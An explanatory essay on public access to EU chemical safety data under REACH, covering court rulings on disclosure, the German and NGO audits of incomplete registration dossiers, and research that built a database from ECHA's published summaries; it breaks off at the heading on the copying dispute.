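Case C-442/14 began when a Dutch bee-protection group asked the national pesticides regulator for 84 documents. The regulator agreed to release 35 of them, including laboratory studies of how the insecticide imidacloprid affected bees, and measurements of pesticide residues in pollen and honey. Bayer, which held many of the authorisations, objected, and a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

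The Court of Justice held that emissions include releases that are "actual or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use". Spraying a field counts, because emissions do not have to come from a factory or power station. Purely hypothetical emissions do not count, so a company could still try, for example, to keep a test confidential if it used a dose far above the one farmers are allowed to use.

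The court also interpreted "information on emissions" broadly. The term covers the nature, quantity, date and place of a release, and its medium-term and long-term effects on the environment. It also covers whatever the public needs to check whether the authority correctly assessed the emissions when it authorised the product.

But the Court of Justice found the General Court's test, that information need only relate to emissions "in a sufficiently direct manner", too broad. The law does not cover information with just any link to emissions, direct or indirect. The Court of Justice therefore set aside the 2013 judgment and sent the glyphosate case back.

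The court set aside the judgment that the Commission had appealed against, but CHEManager's *CEFIC Sees “Dangerous Precedent” in ECJ Ruling* reported that the appeal was rejected. Cefic's alarm made more sense as a reaction to the wider definition of emissions, which could help people who request data on other chemicals.

### How much of the tonnage ruling survives

The General Court required an "actual" release, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgments because a foreseeable release is now enough. Its view that making or selling a substance is not in itself an emission is easier to reconcile with them. The important question since 2016 is how closely the tonnage corresponds to the amount that will foreseeably be released, which depends on how the substance is used.

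Suppose a company sells 400 tonnes a year of a solvent for paint, and almost all of it evaporates as the paint dries. Under the 2015 reasoning, the sale creates only a risk of release, but under the 2016 definition the release is foreseeable in normal use. The tonnage sold for painting is close to the amount that will enter the air, so a requester could argue that the tonnage is information on the quantity of emissions.

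The argument is much weaker for the flame retardant HBCDD. Only about 0.016% of it was expected to escape, so readers could infer little about emissions from the tonnage unless they also knew this percentage. The 2015 reasoning still holds for an intermediate that a factory consumes completely.

ECHA could reply that even the solvent's tonnage is a sales figure with only an indirect link to emissions. It could also point out that the Court of Justice was discussing products that an authority had approved after assessing their emissions. ECHA does not approve a substance when it accepts a registration, so there may be no official assessment for the public to check. This second argument would be less persuasive for substances of very high concern that need an authorisation, because ECHA's committees assess the risks of those substances. ECHA's table of closed court cases lists no later access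 case on a registrant's tonnage, so the solvent argument seems untested.

The glyphosate cases show that the wider definition does not always help requesters. After the Court of Justice sent the case back, the General Court ruled against the two groups on 21 November 2018 (Campbell and Burchi, 2018, *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization*). The document still in dispute was volume 4 of the German draft assessment, according to a later General Court order in *Stichting Greenpeace Nederland and PAN Europe v Commission*.

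Requesters did better with studies of health effects. The EU General Court (2019) reviewed EFSA's refusal to release parts of twelve studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classed the weedkiller as "probably carcinogenic", while EFSA and ECHA had assessed it more favourably. The court ruled for the requesters in this case and in a related one brought by Anthony Tweedale, as the title of *General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies* indicates.

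The different results are consistent with the 2016 judgments. A toxicity study can help readers judge what a weedkiller does after it is sprayed, whereas a list of impurities or a description of a manufacturing process may mostly help someone copy the product.

### Deza's authorisation documents

Companies can also go to court to stop a release. Deza, a Czech chemical company, applied for authorisation for uses of DEHP, which softens plastics. ECHA decided to give a third party documents containing information from the application. Deza challenged the decision, claiming that the information was commercially confidential.

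Deza first asked for an interim order, because winning later would have been of little use if the documents had already been released. In July 2014, the General Court's president suspended the release until the court could decide the case.

In January 2017, the EU General Court dismissed Deza's action. In its later *AQ* judgment, the court cited the Deza ruling when it said that not all information about a company and its business relations deserves protection, since otherwise the right of access would mean little. The documents must contain something that could seriously undermine the company's commercial interests if disclosed, such as its business strategy, commercial relations or particular expertise. A company therefore can't keep a document secret just because it wrote it for an authorisation application.

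### Study reports on medicines

Two medicines cases matter for chemicals because they concerned full study reports, not summaries. In C-175/18 P, PTC Therapeutics tried to stop EMA, the EU's medicines agency, from releasing a clinical study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In C-178/18 P, MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet tried to stop EMA from releasing toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

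The companies argued that the reports as a whole were confidential and that rivals could use them to help develop or win approval for competing products. EMA had agreed to redact some details but not to withhold the reports entirely. The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020.

According to the EU General Court's summary of these rulings, a company has to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in enough detail for a court to understand how disclosure would foreseeably harm the company. An unsubstantiated claim of general commercial risk will fail. The company must also give its explanation before the agency decides, because a court judges the decision on the information the agency had at the time.

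These rulings would probably apply to a full rat study that ECHA obtained while checking a dossier. Study reports are not on the list in Article 118(2), so a registrant could not rely on the presumption of harm to keep the whole report confidential. The registrant would have to identify the harmful passages and explain the harm. If it showed, for example, that an appendix revealed the exact composition of its product, ECHA could redact the appendix and release the rest.

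The cases don't help someone who wants a report that ECHA never received. EMA held the medicines reports because companies had submitted them to get their products approved, whereas a REACH registrant usually submits only a summary. The public therefore has less access to chemical studies than to medicines studies mostly because regulators receive fewer full reports, and only partly because of how courts treat confidentiality.

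### An exporter's name

*AQ v ECHA* concerned an Italian company, which the court calls AQ, that makes ethalfluralin and trifluralin, the active ingredients of two weedkillers. Farmers in the EU may not use them, so AQ makes them only for export. Companies must notify the authorities before exporting chemicals that the EU has banned or severely restricted. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, asked ECHA for a document containing information from eight such notifications.

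ECHA consulted AQ on 10 August 2023. AQ replied on 29 August, after an extension, and objected to the release of its name and address, saying that disclosure could cause a public outcry and damage its reputation. On 14 September ECHA decided to release the details. It called AQ's arguments hypothetical and vague, and pointed out that AQ's own website linked it to the two substances.

Two weeks later AQ argued for the first time that competitors could map the market if the document connected AQ to the countries that imported its products. In court it also offered evidence that a 2020 Public Eye article had made its business harder to finance and had led the Italian Green Party to ask questions.

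The court disregarded all of this because AQ had raised it too late. AQ objected that ECHA had consulted it in August, when most Italian companies are closed, but the court noted that AQ had received an extension and had not complained at the time. A company that ECHA has consulted has no right to ask the agency to reconsider, as a requester does after a refusal. The company therefore has to make its full case in its first reply, often without knowing who wants the document.

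The EU General Court considered the argument that AQ had made in time, and accepted that damage to a company's reputation can harm its commercial interests. But the harm has to come from the information itself, and AQ was really worried about how Public Eye would use it. The law doesn't limit what people may do with documents they receive. The court reasoned that the right of access would become worthless if companies could block access because they expected a biased article.

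This matters for the argument that publicity can push companies away from hazardous products. If fear of criticism justified secrecy, the companies with the most controversial products would have the best case for hiding their names. The judgment makes it difficult to justify secrecy on that ground, but AQ was an easy case because its connection to the weedkillers was already public. An exporter that had kept its role secret could try to show that disclosure would cause new harm.

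REACH's presumption of harm did not help AQ either. A company's name is not on the list in Article 118(2), and Public Eye had not asked who the importers were, so the document would not reveal links with customers. AQ also belatedly objected to the release of its expected export quantities, but it had earlier agreed to this. The court found no clear evidence that these estimates would reveal the exact tonnage that AQ made or sold.

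AQ had not shown any harm, so the court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025 without considering whether an overriding public interest favoured disclosure. AQ had already lost its application to suspend the release in March 2024, and an appeal that July, because the case was not urgent enough. ECHA had then told the court that it would release the details without waiting for the final judgment. Interim orders can decide the practical outcome because a company whose name has been released can't make it secret again by winning later.

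ArcelorMittal and Thyssenkrupp companies sued ECHA in 2016 after it partly refused to give them documents and the identity of someone who had requested information about a registrant. According to ECHA's table of cases, the agency withdrew the refusal, and in January 2018 the court found that there was nothing left to decide. Knowing the requester's identity may help a company prepare for publicity, but after *AQ* that identity is not a reason to refuse access.

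### Who has to persuade whom

The burden depends on the type of information and on whether the agency already holds it.

| Information | Who bears the burden | What they must show | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrant's name | The company | That publication could harm commercial interests, in a claim that ECHA accepts | The court annulled ECHA's refusal for names not public in April 2014 |
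| Exact tonnage | The requester | That the presumption of harm does not fit, or that a specific and pressing public interest overrides it | The court upheld ECHA's refusal |
| Total tonnage band that ECHA has not calculated | Nobody, because the right of access does not apply | Not applicable | The court upheld ECHA's refusal |
| Information on actual or foreseeable emissions | Nobody, once the information qualifies | The law presumes an overriding public interest | The Court of Justice widened the definition in 2016 |
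| Documents from an authorisation application | The company | That specific contents could seriously harm its business if disclosed | Deza lost |
| Study reports on medicines | The company | Specific and foreseeable harm, explained before the agency decides | The companies lost |
| Exporter's name in an export notification | The company | Foreseeable harm from the information itself, whoever requests it | AQ lost |

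## What outsiders found in the published data

Outsiders began checking companies' dossiers while the first court cases over access were still under way. In July 2011, two months after ChemSec and ClientEarth sued ECHA, *Nature* reported on an analysis of 200 dossiers by Costanza Rovida, a consultant chemist in Italy. Gilbert (2011) wrote in the article, *Data gaps threaten chemical safety law*, that companies had failed to fill gaps in their safety data and that regulators had put little pressure on them.

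Rovida worked from summaries of dossiers she chose at random from those that companies had filed on more than 3,200 widely used chemicals. Her main findings concerned reproductive toxicity (harm to fertility) and developmental toxicity (harm to offspring). The tests for these effects are expensive, and a rat study over several generations can cost up to €2 million. A company that lacks a test can propose a new one, argue that it is unnecessary, or use read-across, which predicts a chemical's effects from data on chemicals with a similar structure.

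| What the dossiers contained | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Animal data on reproductive and developmental toxicity | About a third |
| No firm conclusion on reproductive or developmental toxicity | 36% |
| Proposal for a new animal study | 7% (reproductive), 7.5% (developmental) |
| Read-across as the only evidence on reproductive toxicity | About 21% |
| Request to skip the test | 16.5% (reproductive), 11% (developmental) |
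| Data from non-animal tests | 1% (two dossiers) |

At least a fifth of the dossiers neither answered the question nor proposed an animal study to answer it, even if no company proposed both kinds of study. Some of the animal data that companies provided came from studies more than 20 years old, which Rovida said did not meet current standards.

Erwin Annys of Cefic doubted that such a small sample was representative. But a random sample of 200 is large enough for a rough estimate, and the true figure, estimated at 36%, probably lies between 29% and 43%. Companies may lawfully use read-across or skip a test if they justify it properly, so Rovida's figures measure how often companies avoided new tests, not how often they broke the law. Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London, thought each case would depend on the company's arguments.

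The Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, whose European arm commissioned the work, promotes non-animal methods. Rovida concluded from the two dossiers with non-animal data that companies were not serious about such methods. Robert Kavlock of the US Environmental Protection Agency gave another explanation, that regulators were ready to accept few such methods.

ECHA largely agreed that the data were poor. Its director of regulatory affairs, Jukka Malm, told *Nature* that industry had "not taken full responsibility for the quality of data". ECHA had already criticised companies' arguments for using read-across and skipping tests in a progress report on 30 June, 12 days before the article appeared, so Rovida's analysis quantified a problem the agency knew about.

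Malm said ECHA would examine every dossier that proposed an animal study but had the resources to check no more than 5% of those that proposed no tests. A company that avoided testing was therefore much less likely to have its dossier checked. ECHA responded by asking companies to review their own dossiers.

### The German authorities' screening

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) carried out a much larger study for the German Environment Agency. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) examined 1,932 dossiers on chemicals made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, and could assess 1,814 of them. The study covered three kinds of harm to human health and, for the environment, how substances degrade, whether they build up in living things, how toxic they are to wildlife, and how much of them escapes.

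The scientists had inside access and worked from a confidential list of dossiers that ECHA had compiled by March 2014. They used lead registrants' dossiers to get the full sets of toxicity data, and added the dossiers of companies that had registered alone. In a follow-up, *REACH Compliance* (2017), Oertel, Maul and colleagues also compared the substance's identity in lead registrants' dossiers with its identity in other companies' dossiers from the same joint registrations.

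Springer and colleagues sorted the data with decision trees, which are fixed sequences of questions. *Quality observations on dossiers* (Eisenträger, 2015) gives the tree for whether a substance builds up in living things. The scientists classed the data as "compliant" if the company had tested the registered substance in fish under the current OECD guideline, and as "non-compliant" if it cited no guideline or had tested a different material. If there was no fish test, they looked for the company's reason for omitting it. They accepted the argument that the substance does not dissolve readily in fat, and classed a dossier that gave no reason as non-compliant. They classed most other arguments as "complex" because judging them would have taken too long.

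A dossier failed if it was non-compliant on even one topic. Of the 1,814 dossiers, 58% failed, 42% were complex, and one passed. According to the German Environment Agency, 27% failed on two or more topics. Dossiers commonly failed because the company had tested something other than the registered substance without a reasonable justification, or had cited a study without reference to an acceptable guideline.

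Eisenträger reports that the screening took five months and that the project employed two experts on human health and one on the environment. With about 21 working days a month, the environmental expert would have had to screen some 18 dossiers a day, or one every 26 minutes. That is enough time to see whether a study is there but not to judge its quality.

Springer and colleagues did not use "compliant" and "non-compliant" in a legal sense, and a company whose dossier they labelled non-compliant did not necessarily have to submit more data. They compared their human health verdicts with ECHA's official decisions for 31 dossiers, and the two largely matched. But ECHA chooses most dossiers for checking because it suspects a problem, so the match shows little about how often the screening wrongly failed a sound dossier.

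Oertel and colleagues then looked more closely at companies' reasons for not providing standard tests. Depending on the topic, between 19% and 56% of the data sets were adequate, and between 12% and 61% lacked essential information or needed amending. The scientists could not reach a verdict on the rest. They cleared many data sets that the first screening had left undecided, but also confirmed that some companies had skipped tests without good reason.

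### How much depended on inside access

Outsiders could have answered many of the same questions from ECHA's website. Each study's guideline and year are always public, and in 2011 Rovida used summaries to count skipped tests and uses of read-across.

| Question | Could an outsider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the dossier cite a test under a recognised guideline? | Yes |
| Did the laboratory test the registered substance? | Often, but not if ECHA has agreed to withhold the identity of the test material |
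| Does the company rely on read-across or skip a test? | Yes |
| Do all the companies in a joint registration make the same substance? | Not reliably, because much of the detail on composition is confidential |
| Did the laboratory run the study properly? | Partly, from a published robust study summary |

The German scientists' main advantages were a complete list of dossiers and funding for three salaries. ECHA's checks cannot show how common gaps are, because the agency chooses dossiers it expects to be deficient. In 2016, ECHA found important information missing in 168 of 184 checks, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Toxicological data missing in REACH registration dossiers*, but these checks covered high-volume chemicals with a potential concern for health or the environment. The German scientists included nearly every high-volume dossier from the first registration deadline, so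 this kind of selection cannot explain their result.

Results were not much worse for chemicals registered in smaller quantities. In a third report, the German authorities classed 24% of those registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes as non-compliant and 31% as complex, according to Food Packaging Forum's *UBA third report on compliance of REACH registrations*.

### Industry's objections to the screening

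The German chemical industry association VCI (2015) called the criticism of companies largely unjustified and thought the screening had misread many dossiers. It agreed that authorities should punish companies that deliberately left dossiers incomplete. Under German law, a company that gives incorrect or incomplete information in a dossier can face a fine, and an individual can face up to two years in prison.

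VCI's best argument was that the scientists had judged old dossiers by newer standards. Companies had written the dossiers for a 2010 deadline, but the scientists used ECHA's guidance as it stood in March 2014. In the meantime, ECHA had changed its software, replacing free text with standard fields. VCI argued that an older dossier could contain the right information in the wrong place and fail because the new field was empty. It also said the scientists had ignored some parts of the dossiers, such as the chemical safety report.

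Springer and colleagues conceded that they had not separated formal mistakes from real gaps in the data, and that examining how the laboratories ran some older studies might have shown that those studies met the requirements. Companies could have moved the information into the new fields, but VCI said its members put off such formal changes until they had something new to add.

VCI's objection about animal testing was weaker. REACH allows companies to test on animals only as a last resort, and VCI said that a dossier with alternative information could never have been rated compliant. That was broadly true of read-across, which the first screening did not assess, but for the environmental topics, a valid reason for omitting a test was the most common ground for a compliant rating. The scientists also accepted, without checking, companies' figures for how readily a substance dissolves in fat,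 so some of the mistakes probably favoured companies.

VCI also described the check as automatic, while Eisenträger called it manual. The scientists used a web-based tool and fixed questions, but people went through the dossiers. VCI wanted the companies involved from the start, which would have cleared up some misunderstandings. The companies would also have learned which dossiers were under scrutiny and could have updated them before the scientists counted the gaps.

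### How BUND put names to the dossiers

The German authorities published totals in 2015 but did not say which dossiers had failed. The environmental group BUND requested the details under Germany's Freedom of Information Act. In March 2018, BfR gave it a list of 940 substances but refused to name any of the nearly 7,000 companies involved, citing commercial confidentiality. The 2015 report had counted 1,043 non-compliant dossiers. The list may have been shorter because the later checks had changed some verdicts.

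BUND then searched ECHA's public website for updates to each dossier and for the companies behind it. Koester reports in *Improvement of REACH Registration Dossiers* that BUND found 196 dossiers that lead registrants had updated since 2014 and 41 that they had not. It could not find the information it needed for the other 703.

On 21 May 2019, BUND and the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) published the names of the 654 companies in the 41 dossiers, including BASF, ExxonMobil, Michelin and L'Oréal. BUND needed the government's list to identify the dossiers that government scientists had failed, and the website to identify the companies, which were not on the list.

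The published tonnages were less informative. The EEB said that Europe used between 12 and 121 million tonnes of the 41 chemicals a year, a wide range because it comes from ECHA's tonnage bands. The EEB illustrated the problem with dibutyl phthalate (a plastic softener) and the solvents methyl acetate and trichloroethylene. The bands for these three add up to between 0.11 and 1.11 million tonnes, less than 1% of the total, so chemicals that got less attention made up nearly all of the tonnage.

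BUND's method also led it to name many companies that had not written the safety data, because the 41 dossiers averaged about 16 companies each and only the lead registrant submits the studies. The EEB argued that every member of a joint dossier is legally responsible for it. That may be right, but a small importer that bought access to the data has much less influence over its content than a large manufacturer that leads the registration.

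### What companies and ECHA replied

Trade associations responded for the industry. Cefic's director general, Marco Mensink, said the issues were not new and called the "individual naming and shaming of companies" unhelpful, as reported in Euronews' *Hundreds of brands across EU breaking bloc's chemical safety rules* (2019). He accepted ECHA's finding that some dossiers needed better data. VCI's director general, Utz Tillmann, went further and denied any breach of REACH, according to VCI's *Chemiebranche will Qualität der REACH-Registrierungsdossiers verbessern* (2019). He also said that some dossiers needed improvement. In CHEManager's *CEFIC Working to Improve REACh Compliance*, he said that the rules had changed during the registration period and that companies could not revise so much data quickly.

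None of these replies showed that any of the 41 dossiers was sound. A lead registrant could have done so by pointing to the study the German scientists had missed.

Koester reports that Christel Musset, then ECHA's director for registration, said the agency did publish the identities of the lead registrants of non-compliant dossiers and that BUND should have found them. She conceded that ECHA needed to make the information easier to find. The EEB maintained that ECHA withheld the lead registrant's identity in most cases. If Musset was right, the lead registrants of some of the 703 dossiers that BUND could not trace were public but hard to find.

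ECHA also said that critics had confused its completeness check with its compliance check. A company can pass the completeness check by giving a reason for leaving out a test. Only a compliance check examines whether the reason is good enough. The EEB had treated missing tests as evidence that ECHA was letting chemicals with incomplete dossiers onto the market. ECHA's distinction is legally correct, although its Board of Appeal found in 2016 that the completeness check was inadequate.

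### Where outsiders misread the evidence

The most serious mistake in the coverage of the 41 dossiers was the EEB's statement that "according to the German investigation", the 654 companies were "breaking the law". The German scientists had said that their labels had no legal meaning. An unchanged dossier showed only that the company had not dealt with whatever the screening had found, which might have been a missing study or a blank box.

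The EEB also presented missing data as if the hazards were unknown. It listed the companies' hazard identification for trichloroethylene as "missing or incomplete" but noted in the same entry that the solvent may cause cancer. ECHA pointed out that EU law already regulated some of the substances on the German list, for example as substances of very high concern. A gap in a dossier matters most for poorly studied chemicals, which the EEB's count does not separate from well-known ones.

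Others introduced errors when they repeated the story. Euronews reported that the documents BUND obtained had identified the 654 companies, but BfR had refused to name any. It also attributed the phrase "dieselgate of the chemical industry" to ECHA. The European Environmental Bureau's *‘Chemical dieselgate’ on eve of EU election* (2019) attributes it to the Greens, who had used it in the European Parliament. The bureau said on 21 May that ECHA had revoked three of about 95,000 registrations for gaps in safety data, but two days later it said four of about 20,000. The 20,000 figure is close to the number of registered substances, not the number of dossiers.

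Readers of the German studies made similar mistakes. Food Packaging Forum's *Germany identifies data gaps in REACH dossiers* described the 2015 results as data gaps for substances of very high concern, but the screening covered high-volume chemicals in general. The Forum also wrote that the 2018 results showed 32% of chemicals to be non-compliant. The EEB described the same figure as the average share of required tests that were missing, which fits the topic-by-topic results in Oertel and colleagues much better. But "missing" was still too strong, because the scientists had also counted data that were present but needed amending.

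These mistakes mostly exaggerated the problem, and the groups that made them wanted stricter enforcement. The finding that many dossiers had gaps still holds, because ECHA reached the same conclusion with full access. ECHA's director, Bjorn Hansen, told VCI's magazine in 2019 that most of the dossiers it checked lacked important safety information. He added that companies had avoided animal tests so often that many chemicals might look less hazardous than they were. Tests that companies ran only after ECHA demanded them had confirmed this concern.

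### Whether exposure changed anything

ECHA was already checking dossiers before the German results came out. By the end of 2013 it had completed checks on more than 1,000 dossiers from the first registration deadline and found 69% non-compliant on at least one point, according to its director of evaluation in BfR's *Mind the Gap* (2015). In September 2014 its management board approved a new strategy that focused checks on high-volume chemicals with serious gaps and a high potential for exposure.

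| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | ECHA's board approves the new strategy for checks |
| March 2015 | The German authorities present their first results |
| August 2018 | BfR holds a workshop on the quality of dossiers |
| October 2018 | The European Parliament debates the problem |
| December 2018 | ECHA adopts a five-year strategy that includes raising the 5% minimum for checks |
| May 2019 | BUND and the EEB name companies |
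| June 2019 | ECHA announces that it intends to check 20% of dossiers, and Cefic presents a plan for companies to review theirs |

The decision to check more dossiers came before BUND published the names, although the last two rows make it look as if BUND forced ECHA to act. The day after publication, the EEB's spokesman told Euronews that the share of dossiers checked was set to rise to 20%. Cefic's plan was also under way by then. BUND may still have added urgency or made it harder for Cefic to offer less.

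The German screening is more likely to have had an effect. VCI's magazine named it as one of the triggers of the criticism that led up to Cefic's plan. It also gave members of the Parliament a figure for nearly all high-volume chemicals, which ECHA's selective checks could not provide. But the Commission said in the October 2018 debate that it had already asked ECHA to make its checks more efficient by 2019 (European Parliament, 2018). Article 41 of REACH now requires ECHA to check at least 20% of dossiers. ECHA's findings, the German results and political pressure all supported that change, and the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

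There is less evidence that exposure led companies to correct their dossiers. BUND could follow the history of 237 dossiers. Lead registrants had updated 83% of them, but companies update dossiers for many reasons, including orders from ECHA. The other 41 had not changed in the four years after the German authorities published their totals. Those totals did not identify any companies, so each company had little reason to act. Hansen said that companies usually supplied missing information when ECHA asked for it, but not unprompted.

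Naming the companies in 2019 made it possible to test whether publicity works better. If it does, lead registrants should have updated the 41 dossiers sooner after May 2019 than similar dossiers that BUND could not trace. The comparison would have to exclude dossiers that ECHA had selected for a check, and it would require knowing what each update changed.

In 2015, ECHA promised to let interested parties see which parts of a dossier a company had updated. Four years later, BUND still could not tell what had changed in the 196 updated dossiers.

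## Whether summaries are enough and whether the data can be reused

Rovida and the German scientists mostly checked whether a dossier contained the required tests. To judge a test's quality, a reader needs to know how the laboratory ran it, and for most company studies the only public account is the summary on ECHA's website. *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH*, the 2016 study by Ellen Ingre-Khans and colleagues that found 63% of references to underlying sources incomplete, examined how much an outsider can learn from these summaries. Other researchers wanted to analyse thousands of records at once, which raised the question of whether anyone may copy them.

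### Tracing a conclusion to its evidence

Ingre-Khans and her co-authors looked at repeated-dose toxicity, which the dossiers for all 60 substances in their sample had to cover. They took 51 from a list that Germany's BfR had sorted into three groups by how much data the dossiers contained, drawing 17 at random from each group. The other nine were well-studied substances already going through authorisation or restriction. Because of this design, the percentages don't represent REACH dossiers in general. The researchers checked whether readers could find and understand the information, but not whether it was accurate.

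The 60 substances had 499 records for this kind of toxicity. Of these, 435 were summaries of experiments, 62 were for tests the company had omitted, and two were for planned studies. The plastic softener DEHP accounted for 85 of the 435 summaries. Scientists have published a lot about DEHP, so a reader could identify a source for three of its four key studies (those a company mainly relies on).

For the other 59 substances, a reader could identify a source for only 29 of 147 key studies (20%) and 45 of 147 supporting studies (31%). Key studies were usually harder to trace because companies tend to rely most on tests that laboratories ran for them under official guidelines, and ECHA withholds the titles of those reports.

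Readers could learn even less about why companies had omitted tests. In 2015 the website showed only one of four broad categories of reason, and for 35 of the 62 omissions the category was "other justification". ECHA's filter automatically removed the company's explanation in case it contained business secrets, even if the company had not asked for confidentiality. Outsiders could therefore rarely judge whether a company had a good reason for omitting a test.

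The researchers also tried to trace how companies got from test results to the exposure levels they considered safe. They found 297 derived no-effect levels and close equivalents. The records gave an overall assessment factor for 221 of them (74%), but broke the factor down and justified its parts for only 72 (24%). Only 64 (22%) were listed with the dose from which the company had started its calculation.

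If the starting dose is missing, a reader can sometimes calculate it by multiplying the level by the assessment factor. In the invented rat study, the level is 1 milligram per kilogram a day and the factor is 100, so the company must have started from 100 milligrams per kilogram a day. The reader can then look for a study with that result. This fails if two studies found the same dose, or if the company converted a dose that rats swallowed into one that workers would inhale.

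In June 2016, ECHA began publishing the summaries in which companies bring together several studies of the same effect, starting with new and updated dossiers. These summaries can show which study a company relied on, but ECHA still does not publish the justification for each level.

### Asking for the safety reports

Much of the missing reasoning is in the chemical safety report, which ECHA releases only on request. In September 2014 the researchers asked for the reports on nine substances, but withdrew the request because ECHA would have struggled to answer it within the legal deadline. They then asked for the reports on five substances. ECHA held 28 of these, averaging 100 pages each, so the researchers agreed to accept only the lead registrants' reports.

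The five reports arrived after 57 working days, although the normal deadline is 15. At that pace, getting reports on all 60 substances would have taken nearly three years.

The reports contained companies' reasons for omitting tests, and they generally explained the safe exposure levels more fully than the website did. In all five, ECHA had blacked out the names of the people who wrote unpublished studies, and in four it had removed details of the substance's composition. In one it had also removed the discussion of some study results, which a toxicologist would want to read.

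*Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* suggests that companies could submit a second, non-confidential version of each safety report for ECHA to publish. Companies would then do most of the redacting. ECHA would still have to check that they had not removed too much, but only once per report instead of each time someone requested the report.

### Whether a summary matches the report

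Defenders of the present system can reply that nobody should need the full study report, because a robust study summary is designed to contain enough for an independent assessment. Summaries work well for weaknesses that appear in them. If a summary lists five rats of each sex at each dose, and the guideline calls for ten, a toxicologist can see that the study is weak without opening the full report.

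A reader cannot tell from a summary what its writer left out. Suppose three rats given the middle dose developed liver damage, and the company judged this a coincidence and didn't mention it. The summary would look the same as if those rats had stayed healthy. The reply also covers only robust study summaries, which companies must provide for key studies, and not ordinary study summaries.

There is very little evidence on how often summaries omit something important. ClientEarth compared the dossiers on five hormone-disrupting substances with the original studies and found that the summaries left out important information. But an environmental group's check of five substances cannot show how common the problem is. Outsiders also cannot easily extend the comparison to company reports, because they would first need to obtain them.

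ECHA could answer the question without publishing any reports. It can demand full study reports from registrants, so it could have toxicologists compare a random sample of a few hundred robust study summaries with the corresponding reports. Checking every summary would cost far too much, but a sample would show whether omissions were rare. If they were common, the case for publishing full reports would be much stronger, and ECHA would have reason to doubt the summaries it uses.

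### Companies' ratings of their own studies

An outsider with little time might rely on the reliability score that the company itself gives each study. Companies normally use the Klimisch method, which has four categories: reliable without restrictions, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and "not assignable", for studies that don't fit the other three.

*Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data*, a later paper by the same group, examines how companies had justified these scores, again using repeated-dose toxicity data for 60 substances. The researchers called the system "neither systematic nor transparent". Companies mostly justified a score by saying that the laboratory had followed an official test guideline and good laboratory practice, the rules on how laboratories plan, carry out and record their work.

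Good laboratory practice makes it easier to catch lost or falsified data. But a laboratory can follow the rules and still choose doses too low to reveal harm. University scientists rarely work under these rules, so rating studies higher for compliance can put useful academic research at a disadvantage.

The researchers also criticised the focus on reliability at the expense of relevance. Even a well-run test is of little use if the laboratory tested the wrong material, and the German authorities found that this was common in the dossiers they screened.

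### Turning ECHA's web pages into a database

Some questions require data on thousands of substances. To predict the effects of an untested chemical, for example, a toxicologist needs results for as many similar chemicals as possible, but ECHA's website showed only one substance at a time.

For *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* (2016), Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues got round this by writing software to copy the website. The toxicologist Thomas Hartung, of the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing at Johns Hopkins University, led the team, which included Rovida, who had analysed 200 dossiers in 2011. The database they built in December 2014 held 816,048 documents on 9,801 substances. Many of these documents described physical properties such as density or melting point, so the number of toxicity tests was much smaller.

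The software worked in four steps:

- It opened the pages of each dossier one after another, as a person with a browser would, at a pace meant not to slow down ECHA's site.
- It saved each document under the substance's official number, the type of study, and a further number to tell repeated studies apart.
- It searched the text for patterns and converted them into numbers or categories, such as doses, test guidelines and reliability scores.
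- It used keywords to sort studies into animal tests, tests without animals, read-across, and a mixed group of computer predictions and physical measurements.

The third step was the hardest, because companies had written much of the information as ordinary text. A phrase such as "5 males and females" could mean five animals or ten. Hartung told Chemistry World that the programming ran to 500 pages. Even so, the team could extract hazard classifications for only 6,186 of the 9,801 substances.

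Companies had given reliability scores to 539,675 of the studies, rating about 84% reliable, with or without restrictions, and 8% not reliable. Given how companies justify the scores, these figures probably reflect how many studies followed official guidelines more than how many were good.

The most common hazard was skin allergy, which companies had assigned to 1,255 of the 6,186 substances (20%). But for 5,551 of the 9,801 substances, the software found no animal test for skin allergy marked as a key study. Like Rovida's figures, this number is not a count of violations. Of six such dossiers that the team checked by hand, three relied on read-across, one stated that the company had omitted the test, and two had no key study at all.

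### How reproducible the rabbit eye test is

Hartung's team compared repeated Draize tests of the same substance. In the Draize test, a laboratory puts a chemical in rabbits' eyes and looks for damage. The team analysed about 9,700 results, according to Scientific American's *Legal Tussle Delays Launch of Huge Toxicity Database*. A substance that had caused serious, irreversible damage in one test had a 10% chance of appearing harmless in a later one. For substances that had caused only reversible irritation, the chance was nearly 60%.

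Hartung blamed human error and differences in how people interpret what they see. His centre promotes alternatives to animal testing, so it had an interest in this result. But regulators often judge a new method by whether its results match those of the animal test, and no method can match them consistently if repeating the animal test gives different results.

Chemistry World also reported that companies had tested two substances on rabbits' eyes 90 times each, which Hartung called a tremendous waste of animals. Some of these repeats may be duplicate records of the same experiment. The public records do not identify most company reports, so the software could not always detect duplicates. Luechtefeld and colleagues warned that this could inflate their estimates of how many animals laboratories had used.

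Duplicate records would weaken the claim about waste more than the claim about inconsistency, because two records of one experiment should agree. Counting them as separate tests would make the Draize test look more reproducible than it is.

### Mapping similar chemicals

The team also mapped which substances resemble each other, because read-across depends on finding similar chemicals. They described each molecule by which of 881 possible fragments it contained. They then calculated the similarity of molecules A and B as the number of fragments found in both, divided by the number found in at least one:

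T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one molecule contains 40 of the fragments, another contains 50, and they share 36. Together they contain 40 + 50 − 36 = 54 different fragments, so their similarity is 36/54, or about 0.67. The team linked two substances on the map if their similarity was at least 0.65. Someone with an untested chemical could then find its nearest neighbours and see their test results.

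Molecules that look alike do not always have the same effects. An ECHA spokesperson told *Nature* that read-across worked well for fairly simple effects, such as harm to skin and eyes, but was harder to justify for the effects of repeated exposure. Hartung argued that more data would make the comparisons more certain. His database covered 9,801 substances, while a commonly used American database of animal tests covered 474.

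### The dispute over copying

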